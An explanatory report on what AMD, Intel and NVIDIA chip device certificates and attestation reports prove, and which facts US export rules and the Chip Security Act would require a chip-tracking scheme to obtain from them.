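# What GPU and CPU device certificates attest, and what chip governance would still need to know

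## What a chip's device certificate is and how it is checked

A device certificate is a signed statement by a chip's maker that a cryptographic key belongs to a genuine chip with certain listed properties, such as its model and firmware version (firmware is the low-level software that runs on the chip). AMD and Intel issue these certificates for server processors, and NVIDIA issues them for its data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units), which do much of the world's AI computing. Someone with the certificate can test over a network whether a machine contains such a chip.

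A test like that would be useful for chip governance, meaning rules about who may have advanced AI chips and what they may do with them. Governments restrict exports of the chips, and legislators have proposed tracking them after sale. Whoever runs such a scheme needs to know who bought a chip, who has it now, where it is and what it is doing. The makers' certificates contain none of this, partly because of how certificates work and partly because of what the makers wanted them for.

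### Keys, signatures and certificates

A digital signature depends on a pair of keys, which are very large, mathematically linked numbers. The signer keeps the private key secret and shares the public key. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), which US federal agencies follow, the signer first runs the message through a hash function, which condenses any data to a short digest, and then computes the signature from the digest and the private key. Anyone with the public key can hash the message again and check the signature against the new digest. If even one character of the message has changed, the check fails. Anyone who obtains a copy of the private key can make signatures that pass the check, so makers put a chip's secret in the silicon, out of reach of ordinary software.

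A certificate identifies the owner of a public key, which nobody can work out from the key alone. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008) defines the format that most of the internet uses. An X.509 certificate is a short file, signed by its issuer, that holds a subject (whose key this is), the issuer's name (who vouches for it), a validity period, a serial number, the public key and usually some extensions. Since version 3 of the format, from 1996, any organisation can define its own extensions, and chip makers use them for things like model names and firmware versions.

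The format would therefore let a maker add an extension for the buyer's name. It is harder to know whether to believe that name, because the signature looks the same whether the issuer tested the link between key and subject by technical means or simply accepted the subject's own assertion. Cooper and colleagues note that an issuer may do either.

A wiki page of the IETF, the body that writes internet standards, reproduces a real certificate for an AMD server processor, valid from April 2025 to April 2032. Its subject field lists Santa Clara in the United States. This is AMD's address, which also appears in the issuer field, and it does not show where the chip is.

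Someone checking this certificate needs AMD's public key and a way to be sure the key is AMD's. AMD provides this through a chain of three certificates. A key for the whole product family signs the chip's certificate, AMD's root key signs the family key's certificate, and the root key signs its own. Anyone can make a self-signed certificate, so the checker has to get the root certificate from a source it already trusts and store it in advance. The checker can then use that one root certificate to verify every chip AMD has certified.

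A certificate can also become untrustworthy before it expires, most seriously when someone extracts the private key. The issuer then revokes the certificate. In the older method, the issuer regularly publishes a signed list of revoked serial numbers. Cooper and colleagues point out that notice of a revocation can lag by an hour, a day or a week, depending on how often the list is published. An online status service is faster, but the checker has to trust the service, whereas a signed list can safely come from any source. Lists also work only if each certificate has a different serial number. The AMD certificate on the IETF page has serial number 0, and if AMD's other chip certificates do too, a list of serial numbers could not single out one chip. Revocation doesn't stop the chip from working, so only people who look up the revocation status when they check the certificate will notice any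 difference.

### The certificate, the report and the result

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, distinguishes three things that people often confuse when they talk about what a chip "attests". The endorsement is the device certificate, the evidence is the attestation report, and the attestation result is the result from the verifier, which is whoever does the checking.

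| | Who signs it | When | What it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device certificate | The maker | Once for a given key | The chip's key, and the properties the maker vouches for |
| Attestation report | The chip | On each request | Current firmware and settings, with the requester's random number |
| Verifier's result | The verifier | After each check | Claims taken from the certificate and report, and sometimes from elsewhere |

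A certificate doesn't change after the maker signs it, whatever happens to the chip. An attestation report is a fresh message about the chip's current state. It consists largely of firmware measurements, which are hashes of the firmware and settings, and security versions, which are numbers that go up when the maker fixes a security hole.

The verifier's result needs the most care, because it may contain information that did not come from the chip. The result is a list of claims, each a named statement such as the hardware model, and the party that acts on it (a bank, a customer, perhaps one day an export authority) may never see the underlying report. *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues), which defines a standard format for such claims, allows the verifier to forward a claim unchanged, to alter it, for instance to protect privacy, or to add facts from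 a database. For example, a verifier might look up a serial number it receives and insert the manufacturer's name. The standard sets no rules for any of this, so whoever relies on the result has to find out what the verifier does.

The same standard defines a location claim, with latitude and longitude, but chips that follow the standard don't necessarily report where they are. Every claim in the standard is optional, and defining a location claim does not give a chip a way to find its position.

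### One check from start to finish

The details differ between makers, but a check runs roughly as follows.

1. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number it has not used before, and the chip includes the number in the report it signs. This catches replay, where an operator saves a good report, installs altered firmware and then sends the saved copy. A matching nonce shows that the chip signed after the verifier generated the number. It does not date the contents. Birkholz and colleagues warn that a device may sign values it collected long before, for example when it last started up.

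2. The verifier receives the report and the certificate chain. They can travel by any route, because nobody can alter them without breaking a signature. In the NVIDIA check that Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, describe, two of the five certificates come from the GPU and three from the driver, the software on the host machine that operates it. A device with no attestation key drops out at this point, since it has nothing to send.

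3. The verifier checks the signatures, from the report up through each certificate to the root. This catches counterfeit chips, and also reports or certificates that somebody has edited. In NVIDIA's case the verifier discards the root certificate it received and puts in its own copy. Without that swap, an attacker who controlled the driver could invent a whole chain, root included, in which every signature was valid. A stolen key gets through regardless.

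4. The verifier asks whether the issuer has revoked any certificate in the chain. Gu and colleagues describe a query to NVIDIA's online status service for each one. This catches a stolen key, provided that the maker has learned of the theft.

5. The verifier compares the firmware measurements with the values the maker has published. An NVIDIA report has 64 measurement records. The verifier downloads signed files of expected values for the driver and firmware versions named in the report, checks the signatures on those files too, and goes through the records one by one. This catches altered firmware and tampering with the measured settings.

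6. The verifier applies a policy, its own list of what it will accept: perhaps a minimum security version, or no debugging access. This catches the genuine, unaltered chip that is still unacceptable, say because its owner has not installed last month's fix. Two verifiers with different policies can reach opposite verdicts on the same report.

The fifth and sixth steps are needed even though these chips also use secure boot, meaning they refuse to load firmware without the maker's signature. Gu and colleagues give two reasons. A signature shows where firmware came from, but firmware with a known vulnerability still has a valid signature. Someone who controls the host machine can also change the GPU's security settings without altering the firmware.

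A typical AI server contains both CPUs and GPUs, each with its own maker, keys and certificate chain. Intel says this is inconvenient for customers, who have to use two separate services to check one machine, and offers a joint check with NVIDIA as a remedy. For a regulator, a passed GPU check is evidence only about the GPU, so the rest of the server has to be checked separately.

Designers can also choose who carries the messages. In Birkholz and colleagues' passport model, the device's side sends the report to a verifier, gets a result back and can show it to several parties. In their background-check model, the inspecting party receives the report and passes it to a verifier. A designer who expects operators to be evasive might prefer the background check, since the inspecting party then controls when a check happens and which verifier does it. However, this model creates more traffic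 and needs a verifier that is always available.

### Why the makers built this

AMD, Intel and NVIDIA built all of this for confidential computing, not for regulators. Confidential computing protects data from a machine's owner while the machine is working on it. A cloud customer rents a virtual machine, a computer defined in software that shares physical hardware with others. Normally the provider's hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines, can read everything inside them. Encrypting disks and network traffic doesn't prevent this, because the data has to be readable while the processor works on it. In 2017 AMD began selling processors that encrypt a virtual machine's memory, and NVIDIA later extended the idea to GPUs with its Hopper generation. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) gives the commercial reasons as worries about data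 privacy, laws such as Europe's GDPR, and customers with sensitive AI workloads.

This kind of protection is of little use if the customer can't tell whether it is on. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, an article about AMD's system, says the customer needs to know whether the cloud provider has switched the feature on and whether it has installed the latest fixes. The customer has decided not to trust the provider, so the answers have to come from the chip's maker. In the article's example, a virtual machine with an encrypted disk needs the disk key from a remote server to start up. It requests an attestation report from the chip and sends it to the server, which releases the key only if the report passes. To let the customer check for the latest fixes, AMD has the chip derive its signing key from the firmware version, so that old firmware can't sign as though it were new.

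*AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022), a set of AMD slides, lists the fields of the report next to the customer's use for each. The customer checks whether the security versions cover the vulnerabilities they care about and, if they need memory encryption, whether the platform settings show it is on. The unique chip identifier connects a report to the right certificate. AMD needed it for the check to work, and its value for tracking chips is a by-product. In the slides, "owner" means the cloud customer, who owns the virtual machine, and not the company that owns the chip, which is the untrusted party.

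A customer who rents a machine knows the provider from their contract, and often knows which region the machine is in. Such a customer doesn't need the certificate to list the chip's owner or address, which may be why the makers didn't add a field for either. In their standard for attestation tokens, Lundblade and colleagues explain that manufacturers, rather than users, set up attestation keys, and that the "entity" a token describes is always hardware or software, never a person or an organisation.

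Attestation's origin in confidential computing has one advantage for governance, which is that the technology was designed on the assumption that the machine's operator may be an adversary. A regulator has to assume the same. Reports that the operator could write itself would be useless for both purposes.

### Where a fact about a chip can be kept

There are three places to record an additional fact about a chip. One is the certificate, which suits facts that the maker knows when it signs and that rarely change, such as the chip's model. Adding a fact there requires a new certificate and someone authorized to sign it.

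The live report suits facts the chip can measure about itself when the report is made, mainly its firmware and settings. It is the only one of the three that can reflect changes inside the chip. But a chip cannot detect that it has been sold, and if it signs a value the operator entered, the signature shows only that the operator entered that value.

Everything else has to go into a record outside the chip, such as a registry that links the chip identifier to a buyer or a licence. This record is as reliable as the people who fill it in. Birkholz and colleagues describe a smaller version of the problem, in which a company wants to admit to its network only the laptops that it legally owns. The manufacturer's certificates can show that a laptop is genuine, but a stranger's laptop of the same make would pass too, so the company also needs information about its own machines, such as a list of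 their keys.

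## What export controls and chip-tracking bills need to know about a chip

A government that wants to track AI chips needs its own list of them, just as a company keeps a list of its laptops, and its laws determine what the list must record. In the United States, the two main texts are the Export Administration Regulations, which are in force, and the Chip Security Act, a bill that congressional leaders had agreed by early December 2026 to attach to the annual defence bill.

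### What an export licence depends on

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, runs US export controls on AI chips. BIS's *Part 736* lists five types of fact that determine whether an exporter needs a licence: the item's classification, the country of ultimate destination, the end user (the party that finally uses the item), the end use (what that party uses it for), and conduct. Conduct means activities like financing or freight forwarding for a weapons project, so it concerns the people around a shipment more than the chip.

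Export controls classify AI chips mostly by performance. Advanced chips fall under classification 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would deny licences to send such chips to China or Macau. It then moved to case-by-case review, with strict conditions, for some of them, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). Compute Law Blog gives the limits for case-by-case review as a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Total processing performance is a chip's peak rate of operations multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

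Both numbers follow from the chip's design, so anyone who knows the exact model can look them up. The licensing decision also depends on the shipment's route. The milder policy covers only direct exports from the United States, and BIS still refuses most applications to send the same chips to China from a third country.

Several companies can be involved in receiving a chip. Some requirements in Part 736 extend to every party to the transaction, including the purchaser, any intermediate consignee (a consignee is a party to whom the exporter ships the goods), the ultimate consignee and the end user. A reseller might buy a server, a freight company in a second country might take delivery of it, and a cloud company in a third might run it. BIS denial orders against named persons can also prohibit some transfers within a single country, and some licence requirements cover such transfers too.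 A sale between two companies in the same city can therefore be illegal years after the original export.

Breaking the conditions of a licence is itself a violation, so anyone checking whether a chip is where it should be needs to know the licence's terms as well as the facts about the chip.

Some of the prohibitions also depend on what a person knew. Nobody may knowingly export an item to a prohibited end user, or sell, use or service an item knowing that a violation has occurred in connection with it. No register can record what a person knew, but a company that keeps servicing a chip after being warned that it is in the wrong country would find it hard to claim it didn't know.

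### The headquarters of the buyer's parent

On 31 May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) clarified that an exporter also needs a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5, regardless of where the buyer is or where the chip is going. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

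The requirement dates from November 2023. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule moved it into a new worldwide licensing system, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce that system. Exporters were then unsure whether the older requirement still applied. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* cites a report claiming that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries bought hundreds of thousands of advanced chips in the meantime. Tom's Hardware suggests that these purchases could help explain a 366% rise in AI chip shipments to Malaysia.

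A location check would not have caught these purchases, because a chip in a Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia may be at exactly the location listed in its export papers. The relevant fact is who owns the data centre, which is recorded in a company register. The guidance also lets bona fide data centre operators keep using chips they already have, until further notice. An inspector who found such a data centre would therefore need to know when the chips arrived, and under what authority, before concluding that there had been a breach.

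### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Senate bill, S. 1705, on 8 May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster followed a week later with the House version, H.R. 3447. The text has since changed in ways that affect which facts a scheme has to collect, although both bills are often cited as though it had not.

Cotton's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have required location verification on every covered product within 180 days of enactment. Licence holders would have had to report promptly any credible information that a product was not at the location named in the licence application, or that someone had diverted it to a different user or tampered with it. The Commerce Department would also have studied further mechanisms, including workload verification (checks on what a chip is computing) and ways to change how illicitly acquired chips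 function. The bill had no clause on kill switches, which let someone disable a chip remotely.

An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2025) in August had already stretched the deadline to a year. The most recent full text is the one that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered in June for the defence bill. It keeps the one-year deadline and requires a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable verification of whether a product has gone illegally to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo or any other that the Secretary of Commerce adds. The mechanism can take several forms:

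- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic attestations by a US-headquartered company, or another that the Secretary considers reliable, that it can account for all the chips
- location verification by timing signals between the chip and a trusted server
- any other method that the Secretary finds convincing enough.

The "attestations" here are statements by companies, unrelated to the reports that chips sign, so a company could comply with the act without any chip signing anything.

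Huizenga's text covers data-centre products in the 3A090, 4A090 and some related classifications, but it excludes central processing units. So an AMD or Intel server processor is not a covered product, even in a server with eight GPUs that are. A scheme that identified a server by its processor's certificate would rely on evidence about a part that the act doesn't regulate.

The duty to report has also narrowed. The 2025 bill required a report about a wrong user. Under the June 2026 text, the Commerce Department's rule "may" require a report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern, including when there is evidence of tampering. If a chip stays in Malaysia but passes to a company with no right to it, this clause does not require a report. Elsewhere, the text allows the Secretary to verify a chip's owner and location, keep a record of each chip's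 location and current end user, and demand the necessary information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling or distributing it. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the record is optional, and argues that it would help with current enforcement and perhaps one day with verifying a treaty. Rehman was writing about the version a House committee passed in March 2026, but the record is optional in the June text too.

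Huizenga's text provides that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) This clause limits what the act tells the Secretary to require, but it doesn't prohibit a manufacturer from building a kill switch, and a neighbouring clause leaves the Secretary's other export-control powers intact. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by an AI safety advocacy group, overstates the clause by describing it as an explicit ban.

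The same list of limits matters more to scheme designers because it also rules out mandating location verification that requires physical changes to hardware. The Secretary would have to assess possible later improvements within two years of enactment and then annually for three more years, and could make them compulsory. The list of things to study no longer includes workload verification or changes to illicitly acquired chips, although the Secretary could still consider other methods of preventing unauthorised use.

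Put together, the regulations and the June 2026 text give the following list of required facts.

| Fact | Export rules in force | Chip Security Act, June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Model and performance | Determine the classification and affect the chance of a licence | Same classifications, data-centre products only, no CPUs |
| Exporter, purchaser and consignees | Some requirements apply to every party | Secretary may demand information from the whole supply chain |
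| Licence and its conditions | Breaking them is a violation | No separate provision |
| End user | Can make a licence necessary | Secretary may record the current one |
| Headquarters of the buyer and its ultimate parent | Can make a licence necessary in any country | No provision |
| Destination and present location | Country of ultimate destination | Mechanism must detect diversion to a destination of concern; Secretary may record location |
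| End use | Some uses need a licence | Only a possible subject of later study |
| Owner | Matters when the owner is also a party to the transaction | Secretary may verify |
| Tampering | Not one of the five types of fact | Rule may require reports |

### Where the bill stands and who supports it

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 3447 by a vote of 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*, which lists passage by the full House as pending. Supporters then turned to the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress passes every year. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that China objected to a plan to add three export-control bills to that act.

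On 3 December the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, endorsed the chip measures for the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). In *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Faisal (2026) describes this as the last approval needed, since the leaders of both chambers had already agreed. The Chip Security Act was not yet law when Faisal wrote on 4 December, and Congress had not released the final text, so the details could still differ from Huizenga's amendment.

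The AI Overwatch Act, one of the two accompanying bills, would block sales to China of chips as powerful as NVIDIA's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. Faisal reports that the bill also targets Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centres. If that provision becomes law, a regulator will need to know who rents a chip as well as which company runs it.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act come from both parties and argue mainly that smuggling is widespread and that existing controls don't detect it. CAIS Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips, worth $5–7 billion, to China in 2024. It also argues that tracking would let the United States export more chips to its partners, since the alternative is to restrict whole regions where smuggling is common. FDD Action (2026), a national-security advocacy group, endorsed the bill on similar grounds.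 Senator Elizabeth Warren wants every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to" (quoted in Faisal), which would require one item from the list above, the country.

Industry groups have opposed the bill. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a July 2025 letter in which the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and others called the requirements burdensome and asked for a feasibility review first. In March 2026 the association called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". NVIDIA is a member, but Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports Foster's claim that the company's representatives privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". NVIDIA put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests to confirm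 his account. The mandate has changed since the 2025 letter, and a company that cannot ping its chips could now count them instead if the Secretary agrees.

Other critics worry about security and trust. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the bill to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in government access. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports a fear that foreign customers will turn to suppliers with fewer ties to US enforcement.

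CSIS also relays the objection that a chip in Singapore might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor, and its location would be the same either way. The objection is correct, and harder to answer with better engineering, but location still matters because export law treats destination and end use as separate facts. A scheme can help establish a chip's destination without establishing its end use. CSIS would put more money into BIS's investigators, who might find out both.

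### Which fact was false

In an indictment unsealed on 8 December 2026, Justice Department prosecutors allege that a Chinese electronics executive, working on behalf of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, conspired with other businessmen to divert servers containing NVIDIA chips to China. WPTV's *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) and Political Wire's *U.S. Says a Chinese CEO Diverted Nvidia Chips* (2026) both carry the Associated Press's account. Commerce Department investigators began examining Megaspeed in 2024, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

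If the allegation is true, the critical fact was the servers' destination. Nothing in the account suggests counterfeit chips or altered firmware, and servers like these could have passed a certificate check in either country.

In an earlier case that Transformer describes, Singapore charged three men with fraud, reportedly because of evidence that chips had gone from Singapore to the AI company DeepSeek in China. Transformer also quotes Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, on how smuggling usually works. A shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000.

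*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) cites $2.5 billion in sales of smuggled chips, and Transformer mentions a *Financial Times* investigation that found that $1 billion worth of NVIDIA chips reached China in three months.

In Grunewald's pattern, the country on the import papers can be correct when the chips arrive and wrong a month later, so a one-time record made at export would miss the diversion. But relabelling a box does not change the identifier inside the chip, so a device certificate could show which chip had turned up in China if someone could check it there.

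CSIS reports that Huawei, the Chinese technology company, allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. The alleged scheme hid the customer's identity from the start. A signed certificate naming the buyer would have listed a front company, so someone would still have had to investigate the customer.

The purchases by Chinese-owned subsidiaries are different because they may not have required a lie. A subsidiary could give its true name and address, and the exporter could ship to that address. There was no check on the parent company, and no clear instruction from BIS that the parent mattered.

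### Four questions to ask about each fact

These cases differ in who could have known the truth, and when. To decide where a scheme should get each fact on the list, it helps to ask who knows it, when it becomes true, how often it changes and whether the chip can observe it. The first answer shows whose word the scheme would be relying on, and together the answers indicate whether the fact should come from the certificate, the live report or an outside record.

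| Fact | Who knows it | When it becomes true | How often it changes | Can the chip observe it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and performance | Maker | At manufacture | Rarely | Yes, for the model |
| Exporter, purchaser and consignees | Parties to the sale | At each sale or shipment | With each resale | No |
| Licence and its conditions | BIS and the licence holder | When BIS grants the licence | When BIS changes, suspends or revokes it | No |
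| End user | Operator, sometimes only its customer | When someone starts using the chip | With each resale or new tenant | No |
| Headquarters of the buyer and its parent | The companies and their registrars | When a company is founded, bought or moved | Rarely, but without notice | No |
| Present location | Operator and data centre | When someone installs the chip | Whenever someone moves it | Not alone; signal timing can set limits |
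| End use | User | When a job starts | Possibly with every job | The operations, but not their purpose |
| Owner | Buyer and seller | When ownership passes | With each sale or insolvency | No |
| Tampering | Whoever did it | When it happens | At any time | Some kinds, such as altered firmware |

A chip's maker can certify its model but not its legal classification, because BIS can change a performance limit after the chip is made, just as it changed its review policy in January 2026. A certificate that listed the classification would then be out of date. If the certificate lists the model instead, it stays correct, and the verifier can look up the current rule.

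The end user can be hard to identify, because the licence may name a cloud company as the end user while dozens of its customers run jobs on the chip. The cloud company knows who pays the bill, but if that customer is a front or resells computing time, even an honest company may not know who is behind a job.

Tampering differs from the others because the chip under attack may also be the best source of evidence. A chip sends no report while it is powered off in a crate, so no one can tell remotely whether it has been smuggled or is a spare in a warehouse.

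## Reading the certificates of AMD and Intel server processors

The model is the only fact in that table that a chip's maker can certify from its own knowledge. AMD's and Intel's certificates for server processors roughly identify the model. They also contain a number unique to the chip or the machine, which a registry could link to the missing facts. Most of the other fields are firmware versions. The Chip Security Act doesn't cover these processors, but their certificates can help identify a server full of GPUs.

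### The fields of AMD's certificate

AMD's device certificate is named after the key it certifies, the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK). This key signs attestation reports for SEV-SNP, AMD's current technology for encrypting and isolating virtual machines. "Versioned" means that a processor has a different VCEK for each combination of firmware versions, each with its own certificate. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) defines the following fields.

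| Field | Size or range | Plain meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number | Always zero | Normally tells certificates apart, but the same on every VCEK certificate |
| Issuer | Text | AMD's signing key for the product family, such as SEV-Milan |
| Validity | Seven years | Starts one day before AMD generates the certificate |
| Subject | Text | "SEV-VCEK", Advanced Micro Devices, Santa Clara; the same for every chip |
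| Public key | 384-bit elliptic-curve key | Checks this chip's signatures at these firmware versions |
| structVersion | Whole number | Layout of the security versions: 0 for Milan, Genoa and Siena, 1 for Turin |
| productName | Short text | Code name and silicon stepping, such as "Milan-B0" |
| blSPL | 0–127 | Security version of the bootloader, which starts other firmware |
| teeSPL | 0–127 | Security version of the operating system on the chip's built-in security processor |
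| snpSPL | 0–127 | Security version of the SEV-SNP firmware |
| ucodeSPL | 0–255 | Security version of the microcode, the processor's updatable internal instructions |
| fmcSPL | 0–127 | Security version of a further firmware component, on Turin only |
| spl_4 to spl_7 | Always zero | Unused placeholders (Turin has no spl_4) |
| hwID | 64 bytes on Milan, Genoa and Siena; 8 bytes on Turin | The chip identifier |

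Milan, Genoa, Siena and Turin are AMD's code names for families of server processors, and a stepping is a revision of the silicon. The productName field therefore shows a processor's family and revision, but not its retail model. AMD sells many models under each code name, with different numbers of cores, so an official could not work out how fast a processor is from "Milan" alone.

The hwID is the most useful field for tracking because it stays the same when the firmware changes. On Turin it is AMD's public serial number, which the specification describes as a random 8-byte number unique to the chip. Because the number is random, it doesn't indicate when AMD made the processor or who bought it, so it is useful only to someone with a record to look it up in. A registry covering several AMD families would have to accept two hwID lengths.

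Since every VCEK certificate has serial number zero, AMD's revocation list can't single out one chip. AMD could revoke the signing key for the whole Milan family, but then every honest owner's Milan processor would fail the check too. It could perhaps refuse to issue more certificates for one stolen chip, but copies already downloaded would remain valid for up to seven years.

### How AMD issues certificates

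AMD runs a public web service, the Key Distribution System (KDS), that issues these certificates. Anyone can request one by sending a processor's code name, its hwID and a set of security versions. IETF's *AMD Key Distribution Service* notes that the service cannot list chips, so the requester must already know the hwID. If no such chip exists, the service returns an error.

An inspector could therefore use the service to check whether each hwID on a seller's list belongs to a real AMD processor. But the inspector couldn't use it to find out which processors exist or how many a particular company has, and guessing 8-byte identifiers at random would be impractical.

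AMD's service generates each certificate on request and does not store it. AMD can work out the public key for any chip at any firmware version without contacting the chip, which implies that its servers hold some secret material for every processor they can certify.

The start date on a certificate is therefore one day before the certificate was downloaded, because AMD subtracts a day in case the customer's clock is wrong. Two people who request a certificate for the same processor a year apart will get different start dates. A certificate dated yesterday could belong to a processor destroyed last year.

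Customers can also get certificates for firmware that AMD has not released yet. When someone discovers a vulnerability, AMD usually announces the new minimum security version before it ships the fix. A data centre can then download the new certificates in advance and install the fix without waiting for them. According to the specification, a request may contain any security version within the ranges in the table above. But the specification also lists an error for versions above "the latest SPL", which seems to conflict with this. The service may in practice reject versions later than the latest one AMD has announced.

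A certificate with high security versions isn't evidence that the processor runs that firmware, because the requester chose the version numbers. The evidence comes from the signature on a fresh report. If it matches the certificate for the hwID and versions in that report, the signer must have had the private key for that chip at those versions. Older firmware can't derive that key, so if the chip is genuine and its key hasn't been copied, the chip must have been running firmware at least that new.

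### A decoded AMD certificate

The certificate on the IETF page, mentioned earlier for its Santa Clara address and serial number, shows how little a certificate can mean without a signature. Someone requested it on 16 April 2025 and received a 1,350-byte file. The byte values below are in hexadecimal, with two characters per byte.

| Field | Value | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number | 0 | The same as on every other VCEK certificate |
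| Issuer | SEV-Milan | AMD's signing key for the Milan family |
| Valid from | 15 April 2025, 10:27:23 GMT | Exactly one day before the service's reply |
| Valid to | 15 April 2032, 10:27:23 GMT | Seven years later |
| Subject | SEV-VCEK, Santa Clara | AMD's standard text |
| Public key | 384-bit, beginning BD F2 77 | Matches one chip at one set of firmware versions |
| productName | Milan-B0 | Milan family, stepping B0 |
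| Security versions | All 0 | The requester left them out, so AMD's service used zero |
| hwID | 64 bytes, beginning 3A C3 FE 21 | One particular processor |

The hwID in the certificate matches the one in the request, as expected. The security versions are zero because the request contained none and AMD's service treats a missing version as zero, so they give no information about the processor's firmware.

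A processor running up-to-date firmware would not normally sign with the key in this certificate. To check its report, the verifier would have to read the versions in the report and request another certificate for them. Both certificates would be genuine and have the same hwID, but their public keys would differ. A registry should therefore store the hwID rather than the public key, or it would lose track of the processor at the next security update.

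### Whether an operator can hide an AMD chip's identifier

The identifier in the certificate is useful in a live check only if the attestation report also contains it, which it normally does. The hwID in a certificate request is the same as the CHIP_ID field in an attestation report, according to *Package kds*, the documentation on pkg.go.dev for a software library that handles AMD certificates.

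However, the operator of the host machine can blank this field. Rapan (2023) of Amazon reviewed a draft patch on the Linux kernel mailing list that describes the setting. When the host turns on mask_chip_id, the chip identifier in every attestation report is zero. A cloud provider might want this so that customers can't tell which physical machine they are on, but an operator with smuggled processors could also use it to hide their identities.

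Rapan's correction to the draft patch adds a neighbouring setting, mask_chip_key. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) has a section on "Chip Key Masking", so an operator may also be able to withhold the chip's signing key from reports.

If an operator blanks only the identifier, the verifier's simplest response is to reject any report with a zero in that field, a rule that a regulator could write into the verifier's policy. The verifier could also ask the operator for the certificate, which contains the hwID. If the operator refuses, a regulator with a list of the site's licensed processors could download the certificate for each one, at the firmware versions in the report, and check which key matches the signature. A site with 5,000 processors would require at most 5,000 downloads. This would identify a licensed processor, while an unlicensed one would match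 nothing on the list.

None of this works for reports signed with AMD's alternative key, the VLEK, whose certificate names a cloud provider instead of a chip.

The patch describes another setting in the same group, which determines the firmware version the chip reports. The host can use it to make the firmware look older than it is, but not newer, because the chip would need a key that its firmware can't derive. A verifier should therefore treat the versions in a valid report as a minimum.

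### The fields of Intel's certificate

Intel's device certificate covers the Provisioning Certification Key, or PCK. It serves both of Intel's confidential computing technologies, SGX and TDX. SGX protects part of a program in an isolated area of memory called an enclave, while TDX protects a whole virtual machine. Intel supports this form of attestation on all its products with TDX and on some of those with SGX.

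An enclave from Intel generates an attestation key on the machine, and the PCK signs a statement that this key comes from genuine hardware. The attestation key, not the PCK, signs the attestation reports, which Intel calls quotes. A verifier checks the quote against the attestation key, the attestation key against the PCK certificate, and the PCK certificate against Intel's root through one intermediate certificate.

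The next table follows revision 1.4 of Intel's certificate specification (2020). The third SGX type comes from *pckcrt.rs*, the security company Fortanix's source code for reading these certificates, which cites revision 1.5. A socket is the place on the circuit board that holds a processor, and a multi-socket server has more than one.

| Field | Size or range | Plain meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number | Varies | Identifies the certificate |
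| Issuer | Text | "Platform CA" for multi-socket machines, "Processor CA" for single-socket ones |
| Validity | About seven years | Period in which a verifier should accept the certificate |
| Subject | Text | "Intel SGX PCK Certificate", Santa Clara; the same on every certificate |
| Public key | 256-bit elliptic-curve key | Checks signatures by the PCK |
| PPID | 16 bytes | The chip identifier, or on a multi-socket machine the machine's identifier |
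| Component SVNs 1–16 | 16 numbers, one byte each | Security versions of sixteen unnamed components |
| CPUSVN | 16 bytes | Security version of the processor as a whole |
| PCESVN | 2 bytes | Security version of the enclave that uses the PCK |
| PCE-ID | 2 bytes | Which version of that enclave generated the PPID and the PCK |
| FMSPC | 6 bytes | Code for the family, model, stepping, platform type and any custom version |
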